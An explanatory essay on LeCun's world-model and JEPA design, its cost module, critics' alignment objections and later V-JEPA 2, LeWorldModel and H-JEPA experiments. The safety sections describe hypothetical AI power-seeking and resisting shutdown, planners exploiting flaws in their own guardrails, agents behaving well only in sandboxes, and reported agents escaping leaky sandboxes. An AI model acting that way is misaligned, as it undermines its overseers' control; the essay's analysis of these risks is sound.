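# Yann LeCun's world-model architecture and the role of intrinsic objectives in autonomous intelligence

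## What did LeCun propose in 2022, and how would the machine learn and plan?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how the world will change, either on its own or in response to an action. An agent can use it to test an action before taking it, as a driver can foresee a skid without going into one. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed a design for an intelligent machine based on a world model. The machine would learn the model mostly by watching, and use it to plan actions that satisfy objectives its designers had built in.

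Yann LeCun is a computer scientist at New York University. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers). He was chief AI scientist at Meta when he wrote his 2022 paper. By the time of his published conversation with Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he had become executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs.

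LeCun starts from three questions. The first is how machines can learn to represent the world, predict it and act in it largely by observation, since trials in the real world are expensive and sometimes dangerous. The second is how they can reason and plan in ways that fit gradient-based learning, the method behind modern neural networks. In this method, a computer calculates how each adjustable number affects the error, then changes the number slightly to reduce it. The third is how machines can represent what they perceive and what they intend to do at several levels of abstraction and over several time scales.

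LeCun calls the piece a position paper and says that almost all of its ideas have appeared elsewhere. The oldest source he cites is the psychologist Kenneth Craik. DeSegur's history of the idea, *The Eighty-Year Argument*, reproduces a 1943 passage in which Craik says that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives and react to future situations before they arise. Control engineers arrived at something similar in the 1950s and 1960s with model-predictive control, in which a controller predicts the results of candidate actions, carries out the first step of the best plan, then plans again. Their models were usually hand-written equations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the learned version to two 1990 papers, Richard Sutton's on an architecture called Dyna and another by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Neither cites the other,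 but in both an agent learns a model from its own experience and then practises on simulated experience. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the approach with modern networks, training a small controller entirely inside the model's simulations.

### The six modules

LeCun divides the agent into six modules:

- The perception module takes in sensor signals and estimates the current state of the world.
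- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts future states, including those that would follow from a proposed series of actions.
- The cost module computes a single number, the energy, which is low when the agent is well off; it consists of a hard-wired intrinsic cost and a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost.
- The short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states along with their costs.
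- The actor proposes sequences of actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors.
- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand and chooses subgoals.

All six modules are differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. It can chain these calculations together, working back from the final cost to the actions.

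The design has only one world model, which the configurator adapts to each task. LeCun hypothesizes that humans and animals work this way too, with a single "engine" somewhere in the prefrontal cortex. Sharing one model lets the agent use knowledge from one task in another, but it also limits the agent to planning one complex task at a time.

### How the machine would plan

LeCun describes two ways of acting and names them after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2". Mode-2 is the slow one. Take a car that is entering a bend too fast:

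1. An encoder turns the camera image x into a representation s[0], a list of numbers that describes the current state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1] and so on, perhaps simply holding the present speed.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one after another, using s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). A few steps in, the car skids.
4. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores. The skid makes the total high.
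5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total. It can calculate how the total would respond to slightly more braking at each moment, and adjust each action accordingly. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the cost stops falling.
6. The actor carries out the first action of the improved plan, or the first few. Then the agent looks at the road again and starts over.

The memory meanwhile stores states with their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

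This is model-predictive control with a learned model. It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward usually comes from the environment and the agent has to act to find out how much reward an action brings. Dawid and LeCun (2023) stress in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that LeCun's agent contains its own cost function, so it can estimate the cost of an action without taking it. The estimate is only as good as the world model, so a model that hasn't learned how ice affects driving can assign a low cost to a plan that would send the car off the road.

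Step 5 also assumes that small changes in the actions produce small changes in the cost. This assumption fails for discrete choices, like turning left or right. For these, LeCun falls back on older search methods that need no gradients, such as dynamic programming and tree search.

Mode-1 is purely reactive. A policy module maps the current state to an action, a[0] = A(s[0]), without using the world model or the cost module. This takes little computation, and an agent can run several policies at once. But learning a good policy by trial and error is slow and potentially dangerous, because the agent can't calculate gradients through the real world and has to try variations and see what happens.

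LeCun's solution is to use the slow mode to train the fast one. The agent first finds its best action sequence by planning in Mode-2. Training then adjusts the policy to bring its output closer to the planned action in each state. After enough practice, the policy produces roughly the planned action in a single pass. It can then drive the car by itself or give the planner a good starting point at step 2.

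### Why the model would not predict pixels

All of this depends on a good world model. LeCun wants to train it by self-supervised learning, in which the model learns to predict one part of its data from another without human labels. With video, for example, the model predicts the next few seconds, and the actual footage provides the correct answer. Dawid and LeCun estimate that one such sample contains millions of bits of information, compared with 10 to 10,000 bits for a human-labelled example and a few bits for a reward.

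Many different frames could follow a given video frame, which makes it hard to train the model by the obvious method of having it predict the next one. Dawid and LeCun explain that a model that must give a single prediction learns to output the average of the possibilities, and the average of many sharp images is a blur. The model could avoid this by assigning a probability to each possibility. That is feasible for text, since a dictionary has a finite number of words, but nobody knows how to do it for all possible video frames. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers.

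Most of those numbers don't matter to a driver. In a September 2022 ZDNET interview (*Meta's AI guru LeCun*), LeCun gave the example of a road with trees and a pond beside it. A self-driving car should predict the movements of other cars and a child running after a ball, and ignore the leaves and ripples. Until about 2020, he had favoured models that predict such details. He said he gave up on them because attempts to extend the method from text to images had been "a complete failure".

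His replacement is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts the representation of missing or future data instead of the data itself. One encoder turns the observed part x (say, a video clip) into a representation s_x. Another turns the part to predict, y (the next clip), into s_y. A predictor then tries to produce s_y from s_x, with the help of a latent variable z, an extra input that stands for whatever x does not reveal about y. The mismatch between prediction and outcome is the energy:

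E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

Here D is a measure of distance, such as the squared difference. No one observes z, so the system picks the value that fits best, and the energy of the pair becomes

F(x, y) = min over z of D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)).

Low energy means that y is a plausible continuation of x. Unlike probabilities, energies don't have to sum to one, so the model doesn't need to compute an impossible sum over all video frames. LeCun also uses "energy" for the output of the cost module, where low energy means that the agent is comfortable.

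A JEPA can handle an unpredictable world in two ways. The encoder can drop details such as the leaves, so that many different clips get the same s_y, and z can represent the uncertainty that matters. LeCun's example for z is a car coming to a fork in the road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the representation is just the car's sideways position, with 0 for the left branch and 4 for the right, and that D is the squared difference. The predictor outputs 0 when z = 0 and 4 when z = 1. The car turns right, slightly off centre, and the encoder gives s_y = 3.5. The error is 3.5² = 12.25 with z = 0 and 0.5² = 0.25 with z = 1. The energy is the smaller error, 0.25, and the z that produces it identifies the branch the car took.

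Without z, the predictor has to give one answer for all cars. If half of them turn left and half turn right, the guess with the smallest average squared error is 2, which is on the grass between the roads. The model therefore assigns zero energy to a car at that point and an energy of 4 to a car in the middle of either road. With z, the model assigns zero energy to a car in the middle of either road and an energy of 4 to the car on the grass.

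### Collapse, and how to prevent it

Training lowers the energy of real examples, but that alone doesn't keep the energy of impossible examples high. A JEPA can easily reach zero energy everywhere in two ways. The encoders can ignore their input and output 7 for everything, in which case the predictor learns to output 7 too, and the energy is zero whether the car is on the left branch, on the right branch or in the pond. Alternatively, if z can take any value, the predictor can simply copy it. The system then picks z = 3.5 for s_y = 3.5 and z = 100 for s_y = 100, and the energy is again zero everywhere. LeCun calls this failure collapse. Because the energy is low for everything, the model can't distinguish real examples from impossible ones.

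One remedy is to show the model mismatched pairs as well and push their energy up. LeCun argues against relying on these contrastive methods, because the number of mismatched examples may, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the length of the representation. He prefers to limit how much of the space can have low energy in the first place, and gives four training criteria for doing so:

1. s_x should carry as much information as possible about x.
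2. s_y should carry as much information as possible about y.
3. s_y should be easy to predict from s_x.
4. z should carry as little information as possible.

The first two criteria rule out the encoder that always outputs 7. The fourth rules out the copying trick, for instance by limiting z to a few values. At the fork, z has two values, so only two positions can have zero energy. The third criterion conflicts with the first two, and what the model ignores depends on the compromise between them. For example, it ignores leaves because they are hard to predict, even though they are informative.

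A computer cannot directly maximise the information in a representation, so LeCun suggests a stand-in called VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation), which he had published with Adrien Bardes and Jean Ponce in 2021. A small extra network first expands each representation into a longer list of numbers. A variance term then penalises any number in the list that hardly varies across a batch of examples. The encoder that always outputs 7 has a standard deviation of zero, so it receives the full penalty. An encoder could avoid this penalty by repeating the car's position in every number, so a covariance term pushes the correlation between each pair of numbers towards zero.

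This is an approximation, since two numbers can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. VICReg also doesn't distinguish useful information from other information. For example, steadily drifting clouds are informative and predictable, but useless for steering. LeCun suggests also training the system to predict some task-relevant quantities, which would bias the representation towards them.

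### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber objected within weeks that the paper "rehashes" work from 1990 to 2015 without citing it. In a March 2026 technical note, he called JEPA "essentially identical" to Predictability Maximization, a system he built with Daniel Prelinger in 1992. According to DeSegur, that system trained two networks so that each network's representation was informative about its own input and predictable from the other's.

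LeCun answered in 2022 that differentiable world models go back to early optimal control, and that several researchers had used neural networks to learn them before Schmidhuber did. In April 2026 he wrote, "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen." That is a fair reply about world models in general, but it leaves the narrower complaint unanswered, because the 1992 description closely matches the first three training criteria and LeCun cites nothing by Schmidhuber from the 1990s. He does cite Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 work, and he credits a related system that Becker and Hinton published in 1992.

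LeCun also holds that ideas are easy to come up with and that what counts is making them work. His own paper reports no experiments, so it would not earn much credit by that standard. He lists three contributions as probably original: the assembly of differentiable modules, the family of training methods, and the use of stacked JEPAs for prediction and planning.

### Planning at several levels

LeCun proposes a hierarchical JEPA, a stack of predictors, because predicting further ahead requires leaving out more detail. A driver can predict the car's path in detail over the next few seconds. Over half an hour, the details depend on traffic lights and other people, but the driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive. In the hierarchical JEPA, the lowest level makes short-term predictions from detailed representations. Each higher level takes the representations from the level below,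 discards more detail and predicts further ahead.

His example of planning with such a stack is commuting to work. At the top, the plan is to drive to the station and catch a train. Driving to the station breaks down into walking out of the house, starting the car and driving. Walking out of the house means standing up, going to the door and opening it, and so on down to muscle commands that change every millisecond. An hour's journey lasts 3.6 million milliseconds, so nobody could plan it at that level from the start. The lowest steps also depend on things the traveller can't know in advance, such as an obstacle in the hall.

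The planning loop runs first at the top level. Its "actions" are conditions for the level below to meet, such as being at the station in time for the train. For each condition, a cost module measures how far the predicted lower-level state is from satisfying it, and the lower level searches for actions that reduce this cost. LeCun notes that optimising all the levels together would be better than working strictly from the top down.

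Uncertainty makes the search much harder. If z can take k values at every step, there are k^t possible futures after t steps. With two values and 20 steps, that is 1,048,576 futures. The planner would have to sample some of them and prune the rest, as chess programs do. A top level that covers the whole commute in a handful of steps has far fewer possible futures.

### What the paper leaves open

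LeCun acknowledges many gaps in the proposal. He does not know whether a hierarchical JEPA can learn the hierarchy of concepts he hopes for from video, starting with edges and depth and building up to objects and gravity. Nor does he know how much a machine can learn by watching before it has to act. He offers several ways to limit z but does not know which is best. He calls the details of the memory "somewhat fuzzy" and leaves the internal architecture of most modules undecided. He told ZDNET that his group might run into obstacles it could not overcome.

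Four months before the paper came out, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed how to train the critic and the configurator among the unsolved problems. The paper gives a method for training the critic, which learns from the memory to predict later intrinsic cost from earlier states, but gives no method for the configurator. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the design and leaves for future work how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals the agent can reach.

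The hierarchical JEPA fills only part of this gap. It can turn a high-level objective into conditions for the levels below, but it needs that objective first, as a cost that is low when the traveller is at work and high otherwise. The configurator has to set up that cost. Of the other trainable modules, the world model learns from the next stretch of video, the critic from the costs in memory, and the policy from the planner's actions, but LeCun names no training signal for the configurator.

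## What do the built-in objectives do, and would they keep the machine under control?

The configurator chooses subgoals, but the designers decide what counts as a good outcome in the first place. They do this in the cost module. LeCun defines the cost of a state s, which may be the present state or a predicted one, as

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Here IC is the intrinsic cost, and TC, the "trainable cost", is the critic. Both are weighted sums:

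IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each term gives the agent one drive. The configurator sets the weights u and v, so it can change how much influence each drive has from task to task.

LeCun suggests many drives for the intrinsic cost but gives no formula for any of them. A robot's "pain" would rise with excessive force on its body or dangerous heat, and its "hunger" would rise as the battery ran down. Other terms would lower the cost when the robot stands up, affects its surroundings or meets a new situation. Social terms would lower the cost when people are nearby, are happy or give praise, and raise it when people are in pain.

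LeCun prefers objectives to fixed rules because they are easier to write and work better when conditions change. A robot with the rule "turn left at the fountain" gets stuck if the street is closed, while a robot whose objective is to reach its destination can look for another street.

To train the critic, the agent takes a state from time τ out of its memory, along with the intrinsic cost from a later time τ+δ, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error:

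(IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ]))²

Suppose a robot leaves its depot with a quarter-full battery, and 20 minutes later its hunger cost is 8. If the critic predicted 3 at departure, the squared error is 25, and training raises the prediction. Eventually the critic predicts a high cost for leaving with so little charge, so the planner no longer has to simulate the next 20 minutes to detect the problem. The stored states include some that the agent only imagined while planning, so the critic can also learn the world model's mistakes.

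LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to immediate feelings such as pain, and the critic to feelings about the future such as fear. He concludes that machines of this kind "will inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions".

### "Intrinsic" cost and outside reward

Psychologists call a motivation intrinsic when someone does something for its own sake, such as exploring out of curiosity. LeCun's intrinsic cost also covers hunger and pain, because for him "intrinsic" means that a hard-wired module inside the agent computes the cost. A robot that recharges to reduce its hunger is minimizing an intrinsic cost, even though it isn't recharging for the sake of recharging.

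Computing the cost inside the agent makes a practical difference to learning. David Silver and colleagues argued in their 2021 paper "Reward is enough" that maximising reward could produce intelligence. LeCun answers that reward is not enough, partly because an agent that gets its reward from the environment doesn't know the function that computes it.

Suppose a robot's cost is (speed − 2)² and it is moving at speed 5. If the robot contains this formula, it can calculate that the cost is 9 and rises by about 6 per unit of speed, so it should slow down. If it only receives the value 9 from the environment, it has to try a speed of 4.9 or 5.1 to find out which is better. A plan might contain 1,000 adjustable numbers like this speed. One backward calculation through the world model gives the slope for all of them, whereas varying them one at a time takes about 1,000 trials in the real world.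 Reinforcement learners often train a critic to approximate the reward, which gives them a slope, but training the critic also takes trials.

LeCun also argues that reward would play only a minor part in his design, since most of the adjustable parameters belong to the world model, which learns by predicting observations. In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) recommended reinforcement learning only for correcting the world model or the critic when a plan turns out differently than predicted.

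### Curiosity and learning by watching

Curiosity, one of the many drives LeCun suggests, is optional and is meant to give the world model more varied situations to learn from. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun said it could work by having the agent estimate how reliable its predictions are, try actions whose outcomes it is unsure of, and correct the model if a prediction was wrong.

How much a machine needs this depends on how much it can learn by watching, which the 2022 paper leaves open. LeCun distinguishes five ways of gathering information:

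- Passive observation: the agent receives a stream such as video.
- Active foveation: it chooses which part of the stream to attend to.
- Passive agency: it watches another agent act and infers the effects.
- Active egomotion: it moves its sensors without much affecting the scene.
- Active agency: it acts on the world and observes what happens.

LeCun thinks passive data may not cover enough of a complex environment. An agent that can direct its attention, move or act can seek out situations its model predicts badly, but it may need a drive such as curiosity to do so.

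Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, propose a way to decide when to learn by observation, which they call System A, and when to learn by action, which they call System B. System A supplies System B with compact representations, predictions, and prediction errors that can serve as a curiosity signal. System B in turn collects more useful data for System A.

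A controller called System M switches between the two without processing the video or motor commands itself. It monitors a few internal signals, such as uncertainty, low energy, pain, or the output of a built-in face detector, and connects or disconnects the other parts accordingly. During rest, for example, it could disconnect the sensors and motors and have the other systems learn from replayed memories.

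System M's rules stay fixed for the agent's whole life. Dupoux and his co-authors suggest finding good rules by imitating evolution. They would simulate an agent's entire life, score it with a hand-written fitness function, adjust the agent's starting design, and repeat. This would give a controller a training signal, which the configurator lacks. But each life yields only one data point, so the search would need millions of simulated lives. System M also controls how the agent learns. Dupoux and his co-authors don't explain how to break a commute into subgoals. They call their proposal a blueprint and say fully autonomous learning is probably decades away.

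### A worked example: the delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot finds a crowd in its way. It can push through (plan A), take a detour (plan B) or wait (plan C). Its intrinsic cost has terms for battery use, impacts and human distress. Waiting has an intrinsic cost of 0 now, but the critic predicts a cost of 6 later, when the battery runs low. The numbers are invented, and every weight is 1 except the one on distress.

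| Plan | Battery | Impact | Distress | Critic | Total with distress weighted 3 | Total with distress weighted 0.5 | Total if distress reads 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: push through | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3.5 | 3 |
| B: detour | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C: wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The robot takes the detour when distress has a weight of 3 and pushes through the crowd when the weight is 0.5. The choice switches at a weight of 1, where A and B both have a cost of 4.

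The designers could instead impose a hard limit, so that the planner rejects any plan with predicted distress above zero. That rules out plan A whatever the weight, and the robot takes the detour again. But if the distress detector wrongly reads zero for plan A, the plan passes the limit and the planner chooses it, with a total of 3.

LeCun says that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, closed to both learning and outside modification, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Yet the configurator may change the weights. In the example, lowering one weight sent the robot into the crowd even though the drives themselves hadn't changed. LeCun warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the drives, including any safety guardrails, hard to control, and he suggests limiting the configurator to reweighting. The example shows that this restriction isn't strict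 enough. A guardrail needs either a weight that the configurator can't change or a hard limit, and both still depend on the detector.

### LeCun's case for safety

By 2023 LeCun was calling his approach objective-driven AI because the system chooses its actions by minimising stated objectives. In LeCun's slides, a task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail objectives are immutable terms that score every predicted state along the way, at every level of planning.

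He contrasts this with large language models (LLMs), which learn to behave well through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples or human feedback. A prompt unlike anything in that training can still produce bad behaviour. An objective-driven chatbot would plan the content of its answer and check it against guardrails for factuality and toxicity before a language model put it into words. LeCun says in his slides that this gives "guarantees". However, the planner can guarantee a low score only for the state it predicts. If the prediction or the score is wrong, as with the misread distress, the real outcome can still be bad.

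LeCun also rejects the idea that intelligent machines would want to take over. He writes in his slides, "Intelligence is not correlated with a desire to dominate, even in humans", and he calls the fear a projection of human nature onto machines. He would solve the alignment problem (getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend) by trial and error in sandboxes (closed test environments). He adds that people already have practice designing objectives for others, since they make laws.

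His position has changed little since. In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compared the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. He told Manyika that even if AI systems become better researchers than people, "we will still be their boss".

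### Byrnes's objections

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) replies that an agent can seek power without any drive to dominate. Byrnes, who studies the motivations of brain-like AI, shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how such a machine would work. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". A robot that minimises hunger has a reason to secure its own power supply if it predicts that people might not recharge it. Minimising pain gives it a reason to stop people from being able to hurt it, and curiosity gives it a reason to avoid depending on people for new experiences.

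Removing these three drives would not solve the problem. Byrnes thinks the system may not work without curiosity, and says even a goal like designing a better solar cell gives a machine reasons to gain resources and stay switched on. His argument applies only to an agent that plans far ahead and can predict what people might do. A delivery robot that plans only its next street would just drive to a charger. But LeCun wants his machine to plan far ahead, so the objection applies to the design he hopes to build.

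Byrnes also objects that nobody knows how to write a kindness drive, which most people have alongside their selfish ones. LeCun gives only a few phrases about how to do it, so Byrnes fills in a plausible method. People watch videos from the robot's camera and rate how much happiness, praise or pain the humans in them show. A network learns to predict these ratings, and the designers then freeze it and add it to the intrinsic cost. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people to beds and gives them heroin until they thank it. The network could give this scene perfect scores. He offers this hypothetical, which he doesn't predict would happen, as one of countless cases in which the ratings would not match human welfare.

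Planning makes such errors more dangerous, because the planner searches for low scores whether or not they are correct. Suppose the delivery robot's detector misses distress in one harmful plan out of 10,000. If the robot compares ten harmful plans, it will probably not encounter the error, but if it compares 100,000, it will find about ten that the detector wrongly scores as zero. Byrnes points out that the critic has the same weakness, since it must evaluate plans unlike anything in its experience. A more capable planner could therefore make an imperfect cost module less safe.

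In the comments on Byrnes's post, a reader noted that the intrinsic cost takes the world model's representations as input, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make some errors less serious, but asked how a fixed module could read representations that keep changing as the model learns. If the 17th number in a representation tracks distress today, further training may move that information elsewhere, and a frozen detector would still read the 17th number. Keeping the module fixed, as LeCun wants for safety, could therefore cause the detector to fail.

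### How far the replies go

One commenter answered that "immutable" can mean changing very slowly, with each new version of the system. The world model should change slowly too, perhaps very little over five years at its higher levels, so that the cost module and people's understanding of the machine can keep up. This would greatly reduce the problem of changing representations. However, Dupoux and colleagues criticise today's AI because it learns essentially nothing after deployment, and a world model that stays almost fixed for five years would have much the same fault.

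A longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), suggests adding an "Altruism Controller" that would track how much of a plan's cost comes from social drives and how much from drives such as hunger. If selfish drives had unusual influence on a plan, the controller would make the agent reconsider it. The controller might detect that the configurator had turned down the weight on distress, but it would not detect a distress score that was wrongly zero, because it relies on that same score. The reply concedes that the controller could fail and that a robot able to tamper with itself could change even its "immutable" cost. Byrnes answered that he had no idea what code would implement the reply's proposals, "not even vaguely".

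An obvious way to counter the planner's tendency to exploit errors is to add a cost for plans that lead into unfamiliar situations. LeCun's 2023 slides list bad plans in uncertain parts of the space among the problems still to solve. Byrnes sees some promise in the idea but warns that simple versions would stop the AI from learning new things. The added cost also conflicts with curiosity, which lowers the cost of unfamiliar situations.

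LeCun's broadest reply is his comparison with aircraft. Engineers do make dangerous machines safe through testing and redundancy, and the same methods could catch many bad weights and faulty detectors. But a planner, unlike an aircraft, in effect searches for flaws in its own safety systems. Testing each module separately can miss what happens when a powerful planner optimizes a slightly wrong cost. Testing would also reveal little about an agent that behaves well in the sandbox because it has no opportunity to gain power there.

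LeCun applied the engineering view to real incidents after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes him as saying that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the incidents were "totally preventable". In Seoul that October, he said that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks, according to 金融界's Chinese financial news report *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

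These agents did not have LeCun's architecture, so the incidents don't show whether his guardrails would work. But LeCun's explanation partly supports Byrnes, who also expects trouble from machines that pursue the objectives they were given. It also weakens LeCun's own plan to solve alignment by trial and error in sandboxes, which depends on the sandboxes containing the machines.

Byrnes ended his post by asking LeCun to say whether the problem deserves research. LeCun comes close to saying that it does in his paper with Dupoux and Malik, which discusses the risk of "alignment hacking". Evolution selected animals for reproduction, but they follow stand-in drives such as play and exploration, which can lead to addiction or self-harm, and machines with similar drives might go wrong in similar ways. The three researchers call alignment and the trade-off between autonomy and control "of paramount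 importance". They suggest that people should be able to audit and constrain System M, and should choose the fitness function and training environments carefully. The fitness function and environments are the only parts that people would still write by hand, so instead of writing a kindness drive, they would have to write a fitness function that reliably selects for one.

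## How much of the design has been built, and how well does it work?

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Meta has kept building JEPAs, so the main experiments now come from both companies and several universities.

### From watching video to moving a robot arm

The largest test of learning by watching dates from LeCun's last year at Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. They hid parts of each clip and trained the model to predict the representations of those parts from the rest. To prevent collapse, they took the target representations from a second encoder, whose parameters were a slow-moving average of the first encoder's.

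Internet video doesn't include motor commands, so this model could not yet predict the effects of actions. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and the arm's recorded movements. The training used no rewards, and no labels showing which attempts succeeded.

They then used the model to control robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. For each task they supplied a photograph of the desired result, and the planner looked for actions whose predicted outcome had a representation close to the photograph's. The search, which needs no gradients, tried many random action sequences, kept the best, sampled new ones near those, and repeated.

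The baseline was Octo, a robot model that imitates recorded movements. Its developers had trained it on over a million recordings, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on the same robot dataset. Each lab ran ten trials per task, and the table gives the average success rates.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
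| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Assran and colleagues also tested LeCun's argument against predicting pixels. They adapted Cosmos, a model that generates video, to the same robot data and planned with it on the same graphics card. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action, whereas V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, even though it compared ten times as many candidates per round. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2, in the same lab, succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box. Both models grasped the box 20% of the time.

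For the longer tasks, the experimenters gave V-JEPA 2 subgoals. In pick-and-place, these were two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The experimenters also fixed the timing, with a switch to the second photograph after 4 steps and to the photograph of the final goal after 10 more. In LeCun's design, the configurator would choose such subgoals. The experimenters also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

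### Tests with impossible events

Controlling a robot arm tests only a narrow part of what a model knows about the physical world. Psychologists test infants more broadly by showing them impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measuring whether they look longer. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapts this test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, using pairs of videos that are identical except that one contains an impossible event. The model's "surprise" is the distance between the predicted and actual representations, much like the energy in LeCun's paper.

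V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where guessing would give 50%. A model that predicts pixels scored barely better than untrained networks, and so did two LLMs that accept video, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison with the LLMs is weaker because Garrido and colleagues had to ask them in words which video was impossible, and because both LLMs date from 2024.

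V-JEPA's results varied widely by type of event, which the average scores don't show. It did well when objects vanished or changed shape. When objects passed through each other or collided unrealistically, it did not do significantly better than an untrained network. The researchers suspect that it processes too few frames per second to follow such contacts, which matter a great deal to a robot that handles objects. Several of them later helped build IntPhys 2, a harder test with more complex scenes. Most models scored near chance on it, while people were almost always right.

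### A simpler guard against collapse

V-JEPA 2's second encoder prevents collapse in practice, but researchers only partly understand why. VICReg, the method LeCun suggested in 2022, has a clearer rationale but is awkward to use. PLDM, a planning model based on VICReg, has a training objective with seven terms that are difficult to balance.

In 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced a replacement called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation). If a representation has 192 numbers, each image becomes a point in a 192-dimensional space. SIGReg pushes the points from a batch of images towards a round cloud that follows a bell curve in every direction. It's hard to check the shape of a cloud in so many dimensions, so SIGReg picks random directions, typically 1,024, and projects the points onto each one. Each direction gives a list of numbers, one per image. The penalty is the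 average mismatch between these lists and a bell curve.

An encoder that outputs 7 for everything puts all the points in the same place, so every list contains a single repeated value and the penalty is high. SIGReg also rules out the subtler dependence between numbers that VICReg allows, because the numbers in a perfectly round Gaussian cloud are fully independent.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used SIGReg to train an encoder and a predictor together, directly from images. The whole objective is

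L = prediction error + λ × SIGReg

and only the weight λ needs tuning. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder. On Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel beat both DINO-WM and PLDM. It did worse than both on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that a world with so little variety can't fill a 192-dimensional cloud.

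The LeWorldModel paper also repeated the surprise test in simulation. The model's measured surprise rose sharply when objects jumped to a new place, but not significantly when they changed colour. The model could plan only over short horizons, and the paper named hierarchy as the next step.

### Stacking the levels

LeCun's own group took that step in October 2026. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026) stacks up to four JEPAs and trains them together. The lowest level is LeWorldModel. Each higher level has its own encoder, which re-encodes the representations from the level below, and its own predictor, whose steps are twice as long as those of the level below. One step covers 5 moments of simulator time at level 1, 10 at level 2, 20 at level 3 and 40 at level 4. Each level uses SIGReg to prevent collapse.

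Planning works much as LeCun described it in 2022:

1. The encoders turn the current image and an image of the goal into representations at every level.
2. The top level searches for a few long "macro-actions" whose predicted result is close to the goal. It uses gradients, as LeCun proposed.
3. The first state in that plan becomes the subgoal for the level below.
4. The lower level searches for shorter actions that reach the subgoal. To measure the distance, it passes its own prediction through the upper level's encoder, so that it compares two representations of the same kind.
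5. This repeats down to level 1, which produces motor commands. The agent carries out a few of them, takes a new image and plans again.

The clearest result comes from a simulated four-legged "ant" that has to walk through a maze. With a single-level planner, the ant reached the goal in 18% of trials. Two levels raised this to 39% and three to 73%, with less computing than the single-level planner. Success fell to 63% with four levels, but that drop could be chance, since the standard errors were 3.5 points for three levels and 7.7 for four.

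The extra levels plan in longer steps and describe the world in less detail. To separate these two effects, Zhang and colleagues built a control whose higher levels take longer steps but copy the level-1 representation unchanged. This control beat the single-level planner in all four simulated environments, so longer steps help by themselves. But in the ant maze, the three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as the three-level control.

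They also tried the reverse, keeping level 1's short steps but measuring the distance to the goal in a higher level's representation. In the three-level model, this reached at most 22%, compared with 73% for the full hierarchy. Most of the gain in the maze therefore requires both changes together.

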